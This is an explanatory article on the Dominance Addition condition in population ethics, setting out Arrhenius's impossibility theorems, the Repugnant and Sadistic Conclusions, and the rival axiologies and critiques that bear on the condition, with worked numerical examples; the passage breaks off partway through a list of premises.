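# The Dominance Addition condition in population ethics

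## What the condition says and the paradox it comes from

Dominance Addition is a condition in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live. Under this condition, an outcome does not get worse when everyone who already exists becomes better off and new people with good lives are added. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius uses it as an adequacy condition, a requirement that any acceptable ranking of populations should meet. Together with two other mild conditions, it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Most philosophers find that conclusion unacceptable, which gives them a reason to examine Dominance Addition closely.

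Arrhenius (2017) describes two futures in *Précis Population Ethics*. In one, perhaps ten billion people per generation lead short, hard lives that are barely worth living. In the other, around one billion people per generation live about as well as the most fortunate do today. He expects that most people would choose the smaller future. It is hard to find a general ranking of futures that agrees with this choice and has no worse implications in other cases.

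### Populations and welfare

A population axiology ranks possible populations, including populations of different sizes, by how good they are. In his doctoral thesis, *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) requires the relation "at least as good as" to be reflexive (every population is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). The relation need not be complete, so some pairs of populations may be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

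Welfare is how good a life is, as a whole, for the person who lives it. Arrhenius leaves open whether it consists in pleasure, satisfied desires, or goods such as knowledge and friendship. All the lives with the same welfare make up a welfare level. The neutral level is that of a life with no good or bad components. A life above that level has positive welfare, meaning it is good, or worth living, for the person who lives it. A life barely worth living is only just above neutral. Such a life might be long and uniformly drab, have ecstasies that only just outweigh its agonies, or be fairly happy but end in early childhood.

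Views in population ethics disagree about whether a life that is good for the person who lives it also makes the population better. Arrhenius calls the difference a life makes to the value of its population its "contributive value". On the total view, one population is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare, so a life's contributive value equals its welfare. On other views, a good life can have negative contributive value. This is a substantive disagreement about value, and the definition of a good life does not resolve it. Dominance Addition is a claim about how large these negative contributions can be.

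The condition also carries the clause "other things being equal". This limits it to populations that are roughly equally good in every respect apart from welfare, such as cultural diversity or the fulfilment of rights. The clause does not hold fixed the number of people, the length of their lives or who they are. *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (Carlson 2015) explains that the clause is there to allow for the possibility that things other than welfare affect the value of a population. Even with this allowance, the puzzles are not confined to utilitarians, because someone who also values liberty or fairness still needs a verdict on cases in which those values do not decide the matter.

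### From A to Z

Derek Parfit set out the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His wording begins with at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. The total view implies the conclusion, because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed sum. Parfit also showed that one can reach it without assuming the total view, through the Mere Addition Paradox, which Arrhenius (2013) retells in compact form in *Repugnant Conclusion*.

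| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 100, 90 people at 1 | 1,090 | 10.9 |
| B | 100 people at 11 | 1,100 | 11 |
| B+ | 100 people at 11, 900 people at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

Adding ninety people at welfare 1 to A, while leaving the original ten unchanged, gives A+. A+ seems no worse than A, since the only difference is some extra people whose lives are worth living. B has the same number of people as A+, but higher total and average welfare and perfect equality, so B seems better than A+. If "better than" is transitive and all these populations are comparable, B is then better than A. The procedure can be repeated. Adding nine hundred people at welfare 1 to B gives B+, and equalising welfare in B+ at a slightly higher average gives Z, a thousand people with lives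 barely worth living. By the same reasoning, Z is better than B, and therefore better than A. The argument also works with a starting population of ten billion.

Anyone who denies that Z is better than A has to find a fault in the argument. The levelling steps are hard to attack, and Arrhenius reports in the thesis that writers on the subject agree that an acceptable axiology must have some aversion to inequality. That leaves the additions, which rely on the Mere Addition Principle, the claim that adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse if no one else is affected.

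The economist Yew-Kwang Ng attributed this principle to Parfit, and parts of the 1984 book give the impression that he accepted it. But Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, reports that Parfit expressed doubts to him in personal communication about cases where the added people are much worse off than the rest. The thesis quotes a referee report in which Parfit went further, writing that if the extra lives are only just worth living, most people "find it easy to believe that A ...".

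Ng advised those who could not accept the Repugnant Conclusion to drop the Mere Addition Principle. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson also held that, if we had to choose between keeping the principle and avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, we should avoid the conclusion. Parfit's remark challenges the principle more directly, because it is a judgement about A and A+ themselves, which a person could make without having heard of Z. Given this disagreement, Arrhenius declined to use the principle as an adequacy condition and looked for something weaker to replace it.

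### The exact statement

He replaced it with Dominance Addition. Informally, the condition is that adding people with positive welfare to a population, while raising the welfare of everybody else, does not make the outcome worse than the original.

The running example slightly modifies the first step of the paradox. Ten people at welfare 100 become ten people at 101, and ninety people at welfare 1 are added. Total welfare rises from 1,000 to 1,100, while average welfare falls from 100 to 11. Dominance Addition implies that the larger population is not worse than the smaller one. The condition requires only that 101 is higher than 100 and that 1 is above neutral, though exact numbers help when comparing totals and averages.

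Arrhenius's exact formulation runs as follows. Take any populations A, B and C, and two welfare levels Wₓ and Wᵧ, of which Wᵧ is positive. Suppose that:

- A and B have equally many members;
- every life in A is below Wₓ, and every life in B is at Wₓ or above it;
- every life in C is at Wᵧ.

Then the combined population B ∪ C is not worse than A, other things being equal. In the running example, A is the ten people at 100, B is the ten at 101, C is the ninety at 1, and Wₓ is 101.

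The exact version doesn't require the members of B to be the same individuals as the members of A, only that the two groups be the same size. It therefore applies even to two possible futures with no inhabitants in common, where no "existing people" "gain". In other ways it is narrower than the informal version. If two people at welfare 10 and 50 move up to 20 and 60, both are better off, so the informal version applies. The exact version does not, because the life now at 20 is still below the life that used to be at 50, and no single level Wₓ separates the old lives from the new. The exact version also requires the added people to all be at one level. Arrhenius wants conditions that assume as little as possible, since a weaker condition is harder to reject.

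Teruji Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, a note from 2016, gives a shorter statement. Write n⟨w⟩ for n people who are all at welfare level w, with 0 as the neutral level, and write P ≾ Q for "Q is at least as good as P". Dominance Addition is then the claim that, for any welfare levels x > y and z > 0 and any numbers of people m and n,

m⟨y⟩ ≾ m⟨x⟩ + n⟨z⟩.

The running example is the instance 10⟨100⟩ ≾ 10⟨101⟩ + 90⟨1⟩. Thomas's formula covers only cases in which everyone in the original group has equal welfare both before and after the gain, whereas Arrhenius allows inequality within A and B. But Thomas's version is stronger in one way, because it uses "at least as good as" where Arrhenius uses "not worse than".

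### How close it is to mere addition

The Mere Addition Principle implies Dominance Addition, given transitivity and the modest claim that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other. Suppose, for contradiction, that the ten people at 101 together with the ninety at 1 were worse than the ten at 100. The ten at 100 are worse than ten people at 101. By transitivity, the ten at 101 together with the ninety at 1 would then be worse than the ten at 101 alone. Mere Addition rules this out, because the two populations differ only by the addition of ninety good lives. The argument does not depend on the particular numbers.

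Dominance Addition does not imply Mere Addition. Suppose we rank populations by the welfare of their best-off member and, when two populations tie, rank the smaller one as better. A gain to every existing person raises the welfare of the best-off, so the new population is better however many people join it, and Dominance Addition is true. But Mere Addition is false, because if ninety people at welfare level 1 join ten people at 100, the best-off are still at 100 and there are now more people, so the population is worse. The ranking is unattractive because it ignores the welfare of nearly everyone, but it is transitive and complete, which is enough for a counterexample.

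Still, the gap is narrow. Let g be the amount of welfare that each of the ten people gains. By Dominance Addition, ten people at 100 + g together with ninety at 1 are not worse than ten people at 100, whether g is 1, a tenth or a millionth. Mere Addition is the same claim with g set to zero. If populations have numerical values, and those values change continuously as welfare changes, then a population that is not worse for any positive g cannot suddenly be worse when g reaches zero. On such an axiology Dominance Addition brings Mere Addition with it, at least where the original people are all equally well off. (In an unequal population the exact version covers only gains that lift everyone above the previous best-off, and those may have to be large.)

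Arrhenius thinks it more likely that welfare comes in smallest steps, in which case g cannot shrink forever. One could then consistently accept one principle without the other, but the position is uncomfortable. Thomas compares a step of the right size to the welfare a person gets from eating a gram of chocolate. Someone who rejects Mere Addition in the example but keeps Dominance Addition must hold that adding the ninety people makes things worse, and that a gram of chocolate for each of the original ten makes up for it. The same ten grams must also make up for adding ninety billion people, because Dominance Addition does not limit how many are added.

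Arrhenius continued to treat Dominance Addition as a relative of the Mere Addition Principle, which it had replaced. In his thesis, he moves on to another theorem that avoids both. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he wrote that a proof he had published in 2003 depends on a controversial principle, "a version of the Mere Addition Principle". According to Thomas's reconstruction, that proof uses Dominance Addition.

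### "Not worse" and "at least as good"

The weak wording ("not worse") and the strong wording ("at least as good") are equivalent if every two populations are comparable, but not if some are incomparable. Suppose one population has ten people at welfare level 100, and another has ten people at 101 and ninety more at 1. Someone might judge that neither population is at least as good as the other, because the second is better for the ten but adds ninety lives of doubtful contributive value, and there is no common measure for weighing these against each other. That judgement is consistent with the weak wording but contradicts the strong one.

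The weak wording is easier to accept, but fewer conclusions follow from it, because "not worse than" need not be transitive, whereas "at least as good as" is. Suppose that a population P is incomparable both with ten people at 100 and with ten people at 101. Then ten people at 100 are not worse than P, and P is not worse than ten people at 101, yet ten people at 100 are worse than ten at 101. For the same reason, if each addition is merely "not worse", the two rounds that lead from A to Z in the paradox require full comparability.

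An argument can still support a significant conclusion when one step is of the weak kind and the others are of the strong kind. Thomas notes that Arrhenius usually states the weak wording, and works out how this weakens the theorem that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. With the strong wording, the theorem implies that some vast population at level 3 is better than the population of excellent lives, but with the weak wording it implies only that the excellent population is not at least as good as the vast one, so the two might be incomparable.

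## The impossibility theorems that use the condition

Arrhenius has proved six impossibility theorems about population axiologies. Each shows that no axiology can satisfy a few adequacy conditions and also avoid some form of the Repugnant Conclusion. Dominance Addition is one of the conditions in the second and fifth theorems. The original proofs take pages of set notation, but Thomas found versions only a few lines long.

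### The second theorem

The second theorem derives the Repugnant Conclusion from Dominance Addition and two other conditions. One is Egalitarian Dominance: of two populations of equal size, one that is perfectly equal and in which everyone is better off than everyone in the other is better. The other is Inequality Aversion. It says that gains to a large enough worse-off group can outweigh a loss to a better-off group, if everyone ends up equal. More exactly, for any welfare levels x > y > z and any number of people m, there is some number C such that

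m⟨x⟩ + C⟨z⟩ ≾ (m + C)⟨y⟩.

Suppose we start with 100 people at welfare 100.

1. Raise these people to 101 and add 9,900 people at 1. By Dominance Addition, the result is at least as good as the original population.
2. Move all 10,000 people to 2, so that the original 100 lose 99 each and the other 9,900 gain 1 each. By Inequality Aversion, this is at least as good as the population in step 1.
3. Raise all 10,000 people to 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better than the population in step 2.

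By transitivity, a population of 10,000 people at welfare level 3 is better than one of 100 people at level 100. The same steps work for any number of excellent lives, and a life at 3 is barely worth living, so the Repugnant Conclusion follows.

The figure of 9,900 comes from reading Inequality Aversion as the claim that equalising is at least as good whenever total welfare does not fall. The best-off people lose 9,900 units between them, so 9,900 others must gain one unit each. But Inequality Aversion requires only that some number of people be large enough, and does not mention totals. Someone who thinks that a unit lost by the best-off matters ten times as much as a unit gained by the worst-off would need 99,000 people, and could add them all in step 1. Anyone who rejects step 2 outright must hold that no number of people would be enough.

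The second theorem improves on the Mere Addition Paradox because its conditions refer only to higher and lower welfare. Parfit's argument compares averages and totals, which makes sense only if we can measure how much one person's gain exceeds another's loss. The philosopher James Griffin suggested escaping the paradox by denying that we can always measure this, but that reply fails against the second theorem.

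All three conditions are needed. On the average view, which ranks populations by average welfare, steps 2 and 3 hold but step 1 fails, because the average falls from 100 to 2. If populations are ranked only by the welfare of the best-off person, steps 1 and 3 hold but step 2 fails. If all populations are equally good, steps 1 and 2 hold but step 3 fails. Arrhenius used the last two rankings in 1999 to make the same point about a related theorem. Nobody seriously defends those two, but the average view has had defenders, so in practice the dispute is mostly about step 1.

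### The fifth theorem

A few philosophers, including J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare and Torbjörn Tännsjö, have argued that we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so the second theorem is not a problem for them. Arrhenius published a theorem with a more troubling conclusion in *The very repugnant conclusion* (2003), a paper in a volume edited by Krister Segerberg and Rysiek Sliwinski.

According to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, for any population of excellent lives and any number of very bad lives, there is a better population that consists of those very bad lives and enough lives barely worth living. One could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, for example by giving suffering more moral weight than happiness.

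The fifth theorem derives the Very Repugnant Conclusion from Dominance Addition, Egalitarian Dominance and two conditions about trade-offs between people:

- General Non-Elitism: it is at least as good if one person drops by a single small step and enough worse-off people rise to the level where that person ends up. For instance, one person might drop from 50 to 49 while some number of people rise from 1 to 49.
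- General Non-Extreme Priority: it is at least as good if one person, however badly off, drops by a single small step and enough people rise from lives barely worth living to excellent lives. For instance, one person might drop from −40 to −41 while some number of people rise from 1 to 100.

Both conditions apply regardless of which unaffected people exist. In General Non-Extreme Priority, the number of people who must gain may depend on how badly off the loser is, but not on the unaffected people. Thomas points out that some of Arrhenius's informal statements allow this number to depend on the unaffected people, and that the proofs would then fail.

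Each condition concerns one small loss to one person. To get a large loss to many people, the proof repeats the trade-off. This relies on Finite Fine-Grainedness, the claim that a finite number of small steps connects any two welfare levels. For example, suppose one person starts at welfare level 4 and three start at 1. First, the person at 4 drops to 3 while one of the others rises from 1 to 3, which leaves two people at 3 and two at 1. Then both people at 3 drop to 2, and for each drop one of the people at 1 rises to 2, so all four end up at 2. The number of people needed grows with each round, because those who rise in the first round are among those who drop in the second. But it remains finite, so General Non-Elitism implies Inequality Aversion. Repeating General Non-Extreme Priority in a similar way shows that any number of people can fall to a terrible level if enough others rise to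 an excellent one.

The next table illustrates the whole proof with 100 excellent lives at the start and ten very bad lives at the end. As before, a trade-off counts as acceptable when total welfare does not fall.

| Stage | Population | Total welfare | Condition used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | |
| 2 | 100 people at 101 | 10,100 | Egalitarian Dominance |
| 3 | 100 people at 102, 5,465 at 1 | 15,665 | Dominance Addition |
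| 4 | 110 people at 102, 5,445 at 1, 10 at −100 | 15,665 | General Non-Extreme Priority |
| 5 | 5,555 people at 3, 10 at −100 | 15,665 | General Non-Elitism |

Stage 2 is better than stage 1, and each later stage is at least as good as the one before. Between stages 3 and 4, ten people fall from 1 to −100 and ten others rise from 1 to 102, so the total loss and the total gain are both 1,010 units. Between stages 4 and 5, 110 people fall from 102 to 3 and 5,445 others gain two units each, so the total loss and the total gain are both 10,890 units. So 5,555 people at 3 together with ten people at −100 are better than 100 people at 100.

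On the total view, even 3,667 people at welfare level 3 would outweigh both the excellent lives and the suffering. The theorem matters because it leads to the same kind of conclusion without assuming the total view. Requiring far more gainers for each loser would give a much larger number than 5,555, but the argument still works as long as the number is finite.

The proof uses Dominance Addition only at stage 3, where every added life is good. The very bad lives appear at stage 4, in a comparison between two populations of the same size. Someone who finds the Very Repugnant Conclusion much worse than the Repugnant Conclusion could therefore question General Non-Extreme Priority. But they would then have to hold that a small loss to one badly-off person can matter more than raising any number of people from barely tolerable lives to excellent ones.

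### What "not worse" is enough to prove

Both proofs use the strong wording of Dominance Addition. With the weak wording, they still reach a result if we run them in reverse.

Suppose that 100 people at 100 are at least as good as 10,000 people at 3. Those 10,000 people at 3 are better than 10,000 people at 2, who are at least as good as the same 100 people at 101 plus 9,900 at 1. By transitivity, the 100 people at 100 are better than this last population. But even the weak wording of Dominance Addition rules that out. So 100 people at 100 are not at least as good as 10,000 people at 3. A parallel argument shows that they are not at least as good as the final population in the fifth theorem.

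This contradicts Arrhenius's Quality Condition, which requires that at least one population of excellent lives be at least as good as every population of lives barely worth living. But this still allows the two populations to be incomparable.

One version of critical-level utilitarianism satisfies the weak wording of Dominance Addition but not the strong one. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson developed critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed "critical level" from each person's welfare before adding up the results, and also proposed a version that allows incomparability. Suppose we use every critical level from 0 to 10 and call one population at least as good as another only if it does at least as well at all of them. At critical level 0, 100 people at 100 score 10,000 and 10,000 people at 3 score 30,000. At critical level 10, the scores are 9,000 and −70,000. Neither population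 does at least as well at every level, so they are incomparable. This axiology also satisfies Egalitarian Dominance and Inequality Aversion, yet it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It violates the strong wording because at critical level 10 the 9,900 people added in step 1 make the population much worse.

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, doubts that incomparability is a satisfactory response to the impossibility theorems. He argues that if only welfare matters, the reason for incomparability must have something to do with welfare. If the reason is that we cannot compare different people's welfare, then far too many populations are incomparable, and impossibility results like Kenneth Arrow's arise even when the number of people is fixed. If we can compare people's welfare, it is unclear why excellent lives and drab lives should be incomparable. A defender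 of the range of critical levels could reply that there is no exact point where a life becomes good enough to improve a population. That reason is at least based on welfare, though Arrhenius might still ask why the range should extend above neutral.

### Why Arrhenius replaced the condition

Arrhenius ordered the four axiological theorems in his thesis by how plausible their conditions are, and wrote that he had found reasons to dispute some of the conditions in the first two. He left Dominance Addition out of the later two theorems, used it again in 2003 to reach the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and then dropped it again. He says in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* that it can be replaced by conditions that are "intuitively much more compelling".

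Dominance Addition is a problematic premise because many opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion have already rejected something close to it. Under critical-level utilitarianism with a single critical level of 10, for example, step 1 of the second theorem lowers the value of the population from 9,000 to −80,000. Anyone who accepts this theory already believes that adding people at level 1 makes things worse, so they will not be surprised that small gains to 100 people fail to compensate for adding 9,900 people at that level.

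Arrhenius replaces Dominance Addition with Non-Sadism, the condition that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding any number of bad lives. Non-Sadism allows that adding good lives may make a population worse, but critical-level utilitarianism still violates it. With a critical level of 10, adding ten people at 5 contributes −50, while adding one person at −10 contributes only −20, so it is better to add the person whose life is bad. The average view also violates Non-Sadism. If we start with 100 people at 100, adding one person at −100 lowers the average to about 98, while adding 100 people at 90 lowers it to 95. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. If Non-Sadism is as secure as he takes it to be, violating it is a more serious problem for these theories than violating Dominance Addition.

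The third theorem combines Non-Sadism with Egalitarian Dominance, Inequality Aversion and Non-Extreme Priority, which is the special case of General Non-Extreme Priority where the loser falls from a life barely worth living to a slightly bad one. With the same rule about total welfare as before, the proof runs as follows:

1. Start with 100 people at 100 and two people at 3.
2. Lower one of the two to −1 and raise the other to 100. By Non-Extreme Priority, this is at least as good.
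3. Replace the person at −1 with 9,898 people at 1. By Non-Sadism, this is at least as good.
4. Move all 9,999 people to 2, which is at least as good by Inequality Aversion, and then to 3, which is better by Egalitarian Dominance.

In this proof, the large group of people with drab lives replaces one slightly bad life, whereas in the second theorem it is added alongside a benefit to the existing people. The conclusion also differs. Two people at 3 appear in both the first population and the last, so the proof shows that adding 9,997 people at 3 to these two is better than adding 100 people at 100. Thomas calls the general form of this result Repugnant Addition. It is weaker than the Repugnant Conclusion because it requires only some background population to which adding the drab lives is better. Someone could therefore accept Repugnant Addition and still deny that a population consisting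 only of drab lives is ever better than one of excellent lives.

The fourth theorem derives Repugnant Addition from an even weaker premise, Weak Non-Sadism, which requires only that there is some number of very bad lives such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those very bad lives. The proof therefore has to lower many people to a terrible level, rather than one person to −1. This takes many small steps, so the theorem needs stronger trade-off conditions than the third.

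The sixth theorem derives a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion with a background population from the same premises as the fourth. Thomas found and corrected a mistake in Arrhenius's proof. The corrected proof gives a slightly weaker conclusion, in which the choice of background population may depend on the number of very bad lives and how bad they are.

The table below follows Thomas's reconstruction. All six theorems also assume Egalitarian Dominance. Under the Quantity condition in the first theorem, a large enough increase in numbers makes up for a slight fall in everyone's welfare. Non-Elitism is General Non-Elitism limited to cases where the unaffected people's welfare lies between the better-off person's and the worse-off group's.

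| Theorem | Condition on adding people | Trade-off conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Quantity | None | Repugnant Conclusion |
| Second | Dominance Addition | Inequality Aversion | Repugnant Conclusion |
| Third | Non-Sadism | Inequality Aversion, Non-Extreme Priority | Repugnant Addition |
| Fourth | Weak Non-Sadism | Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority | Repugnant Addition |
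| Fifth | Dominance Addition | General Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority | Very Repugnant Conclusion |
| Sixth | Weak Non-Sadism | Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority | Very Repugnant Conclusion with a background population |

### Similar names and different numbers

Arrhenius's terminology varies between publications in two ways that can mislead readers. First, the 2000 article on welfarist axiologies contains a "Dominance Principle" and an "Addition Principle" that, despite their names, do not together imply Dominance Addition. The Dominance Principle is Egalitarian Dominance without the requirement that the better population be perfectly equal. According to the Addition Principle, if adding some people who are worse off than the existing population is bad, then adding a greater number of people who are even worse off is at least as bad. This does not imply that adding anyone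 is harmless. The average view satisfies both principles but violates Dominance Addition.

The numbering of the theorems differs between sources. The "fifth" and "sixth" theorems in the thesis are versions of the second and third that concern right and wrong choices instead of better and worse populations. The fifth theorem in the table dates from 2003, and Carlson takes the label "sixth" from a later book manuscript by Arrhenius.

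The thesis's fifth theorem also uses a version of Dominance Addition, which says that if it is wrong to add people with good lives while making everyone else better off, then it is also wrong, in the same situation, to add no one. Suppose someone must choose between the four populations in the second theorem. Choosing 10,000 people at 2 is wrong, because 10,000 people at 3 are available. By the corresponding version of Inequality Aversion, it is then wrong to choose 100 people at 101 together with 9,900 at 1. By the new version of Dominance Addition, it is also wrong to choose 100 people at 100. If excellent lives take priority over drab ones, and it is wrong to choose these 100 excellent lives, then it is also wrong to choose the last option, 10,000 drab lives at 3. Every option is therefore wrong, although Arrhenius holds that any acceptable morality must leave at least one permissible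 option in every situation. This argument does not assume that "better than" is transitive.

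## The case for rejecting the condition

The average view, critical-level utilitarianism and Ng's variable-value theory all avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and violate Dominance Addition. On each theory, adding people with poor but positive lives can make a population worse, and adding enough of them outweighs any fixed gain to the existing people.

### How the theories treat the running example

In the running example, the welfare of ten people rises from 100 to 101, and ninety new people join them with welfare 1. The last column of the table shows how much each of the ten would need to gain for the population not to become worse.

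| Theory | Value of n people | Before | After | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average view | total welfare ÷ n | 100 | 11 | 891 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, level 5 | total welfare − 5n | 950 | 600 | 36 |
| Ng's theory, k = 0.9 | average welfare × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹) | about 651 | about 110 | about 542 |

Someone drawn to the average view thinks that a population is better when its members live better on average, and that their number does not matter in itself. The change in the example turns a population in which everyone thrives into one in which nine in ten people have lives barely worth living. It also introduces a great deal of inequality, which someone might see as another reason to think the change is for the worse.

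On the average view, however, the value of adding a person depends on how well off everyone else is. A life at 50 improves a population that averages 40 and worsens one that averages 60, so whether it would be good to have a child could depend on how well people lived in the distant past. Critical-level utilitarianism, which Blackorby and Donaldson introduced in 1984, avoids this by measuring every life against the same fixed level. If that level is 5, the original ten people gain 10 units in total and each of the ninety newcomers subtracts 4, so the value falls by 350.

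Thomas Hurka proposed variable-value theories in 1983 as a compromise between the total and average views, and Ng gave the idea a precise formula. The number k lies between 0 and 1, and the value of extra people declines faster when k is smaller. The theory behaves much like the total view in small populations and like the average view in large ones, where the sum in brackets approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − k). When k is 0.9, the ceiling is 10, so a population at welfare level 3 is worth less than 30 however many people it contains, while ten people at level 100 are worth 651.

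Ng admitted that this violates Mere Addition but recommended choosing a k close to one. Additions would then do no harm in the most compelling cases, where the newcomers are not much worse off than everyone else and the population is not yet very large. Arrhenius objects that a k close to one also makes the theory behave more like the total view, even in large populations. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, supported this objection empirically. They required two leading variable-value theories to satisfy a very weak instance of Mere Addition, given plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time. Both theories came out nearly the same as the total view, so their implications would be almost as repugnant to someone who adopted them only to escape the Repugnant Conclusion.

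A variable-value theory can satisfy Dominance Addition if it discounts people's welfare by rank. Theodore Sider described one that counts the best-off person's welfare in full, multiplies the next person's by k, the next by k², and so on, with a separate sequence for bad lives. With k = 0.9, the value in the running example rises from about 651 to about 661. But two people at 50 have a total value of 95, while one at 60 and one at 39 have a total value of 95.1. The theory therefore ranks the second population higher despite its greater inequality and lower total welfare, which is why Sider did not endorse it.

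### Adding bad lives instead of good ones

The main drawback of the theories in the table is that they imply the Sadistic Conclusion. In Arrhenius's example, the critical level is 10, and adding one person at −10 is better than adding ten people at 5. Ng's theory also implies it. Suppose k is 0.9 and the world contains one person at 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

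The average view also gives the wrong result when most lives are bad. Parfit imagined a hell in which tyrants torment nearly everyone and truthfully promise to make any new children suffer slightly less than their parents. Having the children would raise the average, so the average view implies that having them would be better. Ng's theory has the same implication when the population is large.

Critical-level utilitarianism gives the right answer about Parfit's hell, but it implies that for any population in which everyone has a bad life, there is a worse one in which everyone has a good life. Arrhenius calls this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 5, a million people at −100 have a value of −105 million, while 27 million people at 1, all with lives worth living, have a lower value of −108 million.

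Few theories could violate Dominance Addition without implying the Sadistic Conclusion, given a result in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion* (Franz and Spears 2020). Franz and Spears assume that the ranking of populations is complete and transitive, that it varies continuously with welfare, and that a population of fixed size improves when someone gains and nobody loses. They also assume Consistent Expansion, which says that if adding some people at a given level makes a population worse, adding some larger number at that level makes it worse still. They show that any ranking that meets these requirements and violates Mere Addition implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

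Suppose that adding one person with a good life makes a population worse. Adding one person at the neutral level must then be even worse, and adding several people at that level must be worse still. By continuity, adding several people slightly above neutral is also worse than adding one person slightly below it. With a critical level of 5, for example, adding one person at −1 subtracts 6 from the population's value, and adding two people at 1 subtracts 8.

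If raising everyone's welfare improves a population, but raising it and adding good lives makes the population worse, then adding the lives must itself have made it worse. So anyone who accepts these axioms and thinks Dominance Addition fails in some case must accept the Sadistic Conclusion. The other direction of the equivalence, from Mere Addition to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion, needs a further axiom that adding bad lives never makes a population better.

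Maximin, which ranks populations by the welfare of their worst-off member, violates Dominance Addition because that welfare falls from 100 to 1 in the running example. Yet it never ranks adding a bad life above adding good ones. It avoids the result because it also violates Consistent Expansion. However, maximin implies that avoiding one slightly bad life matters more than any number of excellent lives.

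Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, prove a related result without Consistent Expansion. They consider every theory on which a population of n people at the same level a has value f(n)(a − γ), where γ is a reference level and f never decreases as the population grows. The average view, critical-level utilitarianism and Ng's theory fit this formula. Every such theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion, provided that inequalities within a group become negligible once enough other people exist.

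Bossert accepts the Sadistic Conclusion. Franz and Spears quote his explanation that, to a critical-level utilitarian, the competing additions are "not very attractive to begin with". This reply is fair when the choice is between adding ten people at welfare level 5 and adding one at −10, since both options make things worse, but it is less convincing when the choice is between adding a million people in agony and adding 27 million people whose lives are worth living.

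Another option is to allow incomparability. *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value* (Gustafsson 2019) discusses critical-range utilitarianism, which uses a range of critical levels and can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. Its standard form still implies that, for any population of bad lives, some population of good lives is no better. Gustafsson defends a version without this implication, in which some lives are "undistinguished" rather than good, bad or neutral. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) identifies another class of rankings that avoid both conclusions, though strengthening the requirements to avoid them leads to new impossibility results.

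### Whether the condition has any appeal of its own

The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that people who reject Mere Addition should not be troubled by violating Dominance Addition. Dominance Addition concerns changes that benefit existing people, which is clearly good, and also add good lives. If adding good lives is never bad, as Mere Addition implies, such a change can hardly be bad overall. But if Mere Addition is false, adding the lives can be bad, and the gain to existing people may not always outweigh this. Francis thinks Dominance Addition appeals to us only because adding good lives seems harmless.

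Francis makes the same point about Non-Sadism. Adding a bad life is certainly bad, but if adding good lives can also be bad, there is little reason to expect that adding a bad life is always worse.

Weak Non-Sadism seems safer, because it compares good lives with a large number of terrible ones. Suppose a thousand lives at −100 are meant to be so bad that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding them. Francis imagines a background population with trillions of excellent lives for each of the terrible ones, and argues as follows:

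1. Add enough barely good lives to the excellent ones, and the result is worse than a population Z of the same size in which everyone is at a slightly higher, but still barely good, level. This follows from the usual trade-offs between better-off and worse-off people.
2. Anyone who avoids the Repugnant Conclusion can hold that the excellent lives alone are not worse than Z. Adding a thousand terrible lives to so many excellent ones plausibly makes no difference to that verdict.
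3. By transitivity, adding the barely good lives is not at least as good as adding the terrible ones, so Weak Non-Sadism is false.

Someone who thinks that no number of excellent lives can make up for a thousand terrible ones can challenge Step 2. The argument about Dominance Addition does not depend on any such judgement, and the obvious attempts to support the condition independently do not defeat it. Someone who thinks that a mere addition can make things worse need not be persuaded by the point that no one has grounds for complaint when everyone in the original population gains and nobody in the new one has a bad life. No one has grounds for complaint after a mere addition either, so they already accept that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

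Particular cases give the condition little support. If ten people's welfare rises from 100 to 200 and one person joins them at 1, it is hard to believe that the population is worse. It is better on the theories in the table too, since the average rises to about 182, the critical-level value rises from 950 to 1,946, and Ng's value roughly doubles. These theories conflict with Dominance Addition when the gains are small relative to the additions, as when ten people each get a gram of chocolate and ninety billion people join them at level 1. If that change seems harmless, it is surely because adding the ninety billion lives seems harmless, not because of the chocolate.

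Still, the argument does not show that Dominance Addition is false. Francis allows that one could take it as showing how much one must give up to deny Mere Addition. Someone undecided about Mere Addition can reasonably count the loss of Dominance Addition, Non-Sadism and perhaps Weak Non-Sadism as a reason against denying it.

### A theorem without Mere Addition

Francis then proves a theorem, the Additive Impossibility Result, that uses no version of Mere Addition. It keeps Finite Fine-Grainedness, General Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority, with "better" in place of "at least as good". It replaces transitivity with Acyclicity, which rules out a series of populations, each better than the one before, that ends where it began. The other two premises are:

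- Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism: some population of bad lives is so large and so bad that it is worse, on its own, than any population consisting only of good lives.
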